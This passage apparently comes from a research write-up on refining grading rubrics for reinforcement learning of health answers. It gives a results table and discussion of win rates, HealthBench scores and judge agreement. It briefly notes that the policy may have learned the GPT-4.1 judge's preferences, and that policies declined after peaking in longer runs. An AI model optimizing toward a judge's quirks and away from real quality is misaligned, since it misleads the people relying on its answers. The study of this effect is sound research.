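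| Rubric refined with | Health win rate (%) | HealthBench score | Agreement on strong answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No answers | 21.7 | 0.300 | 40.3 |
| One good pair | 22.4 | 0.291 | 42.2 |
| One great pair | 26.5 | 0.316 | 45.8 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4 | 0.335 | 49.2 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4 | 0.351 | 47.9 |

Ties counted as errors, so agreement below 50% doesn't mean that the rubrics were worse than chance. Although refinement breaks ties and Viswanathan and colleagues create them, the two aims are compatible if the new criteria reflect real differences in quality.

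Accuracy at the top doesn't explain all of the improvement. The last rubric had the highest win rate but agreed with GPT-4.1 on strong answers slightly less often than the one before it. Agreement on weaker answers also rose, from 66.2% for the first rubric to 69.8% for the last.

GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the policy may partly have learned that model's preferences. HealthBench scores also rose, and they are better evidence because experts wrote that benchmark's criteria. In longer runs, policies trained on the first rubrics or on rubrics refined with a single pair peaked early and then declined quickly. Policies trained on the most refined rubrics also declined, but much later.
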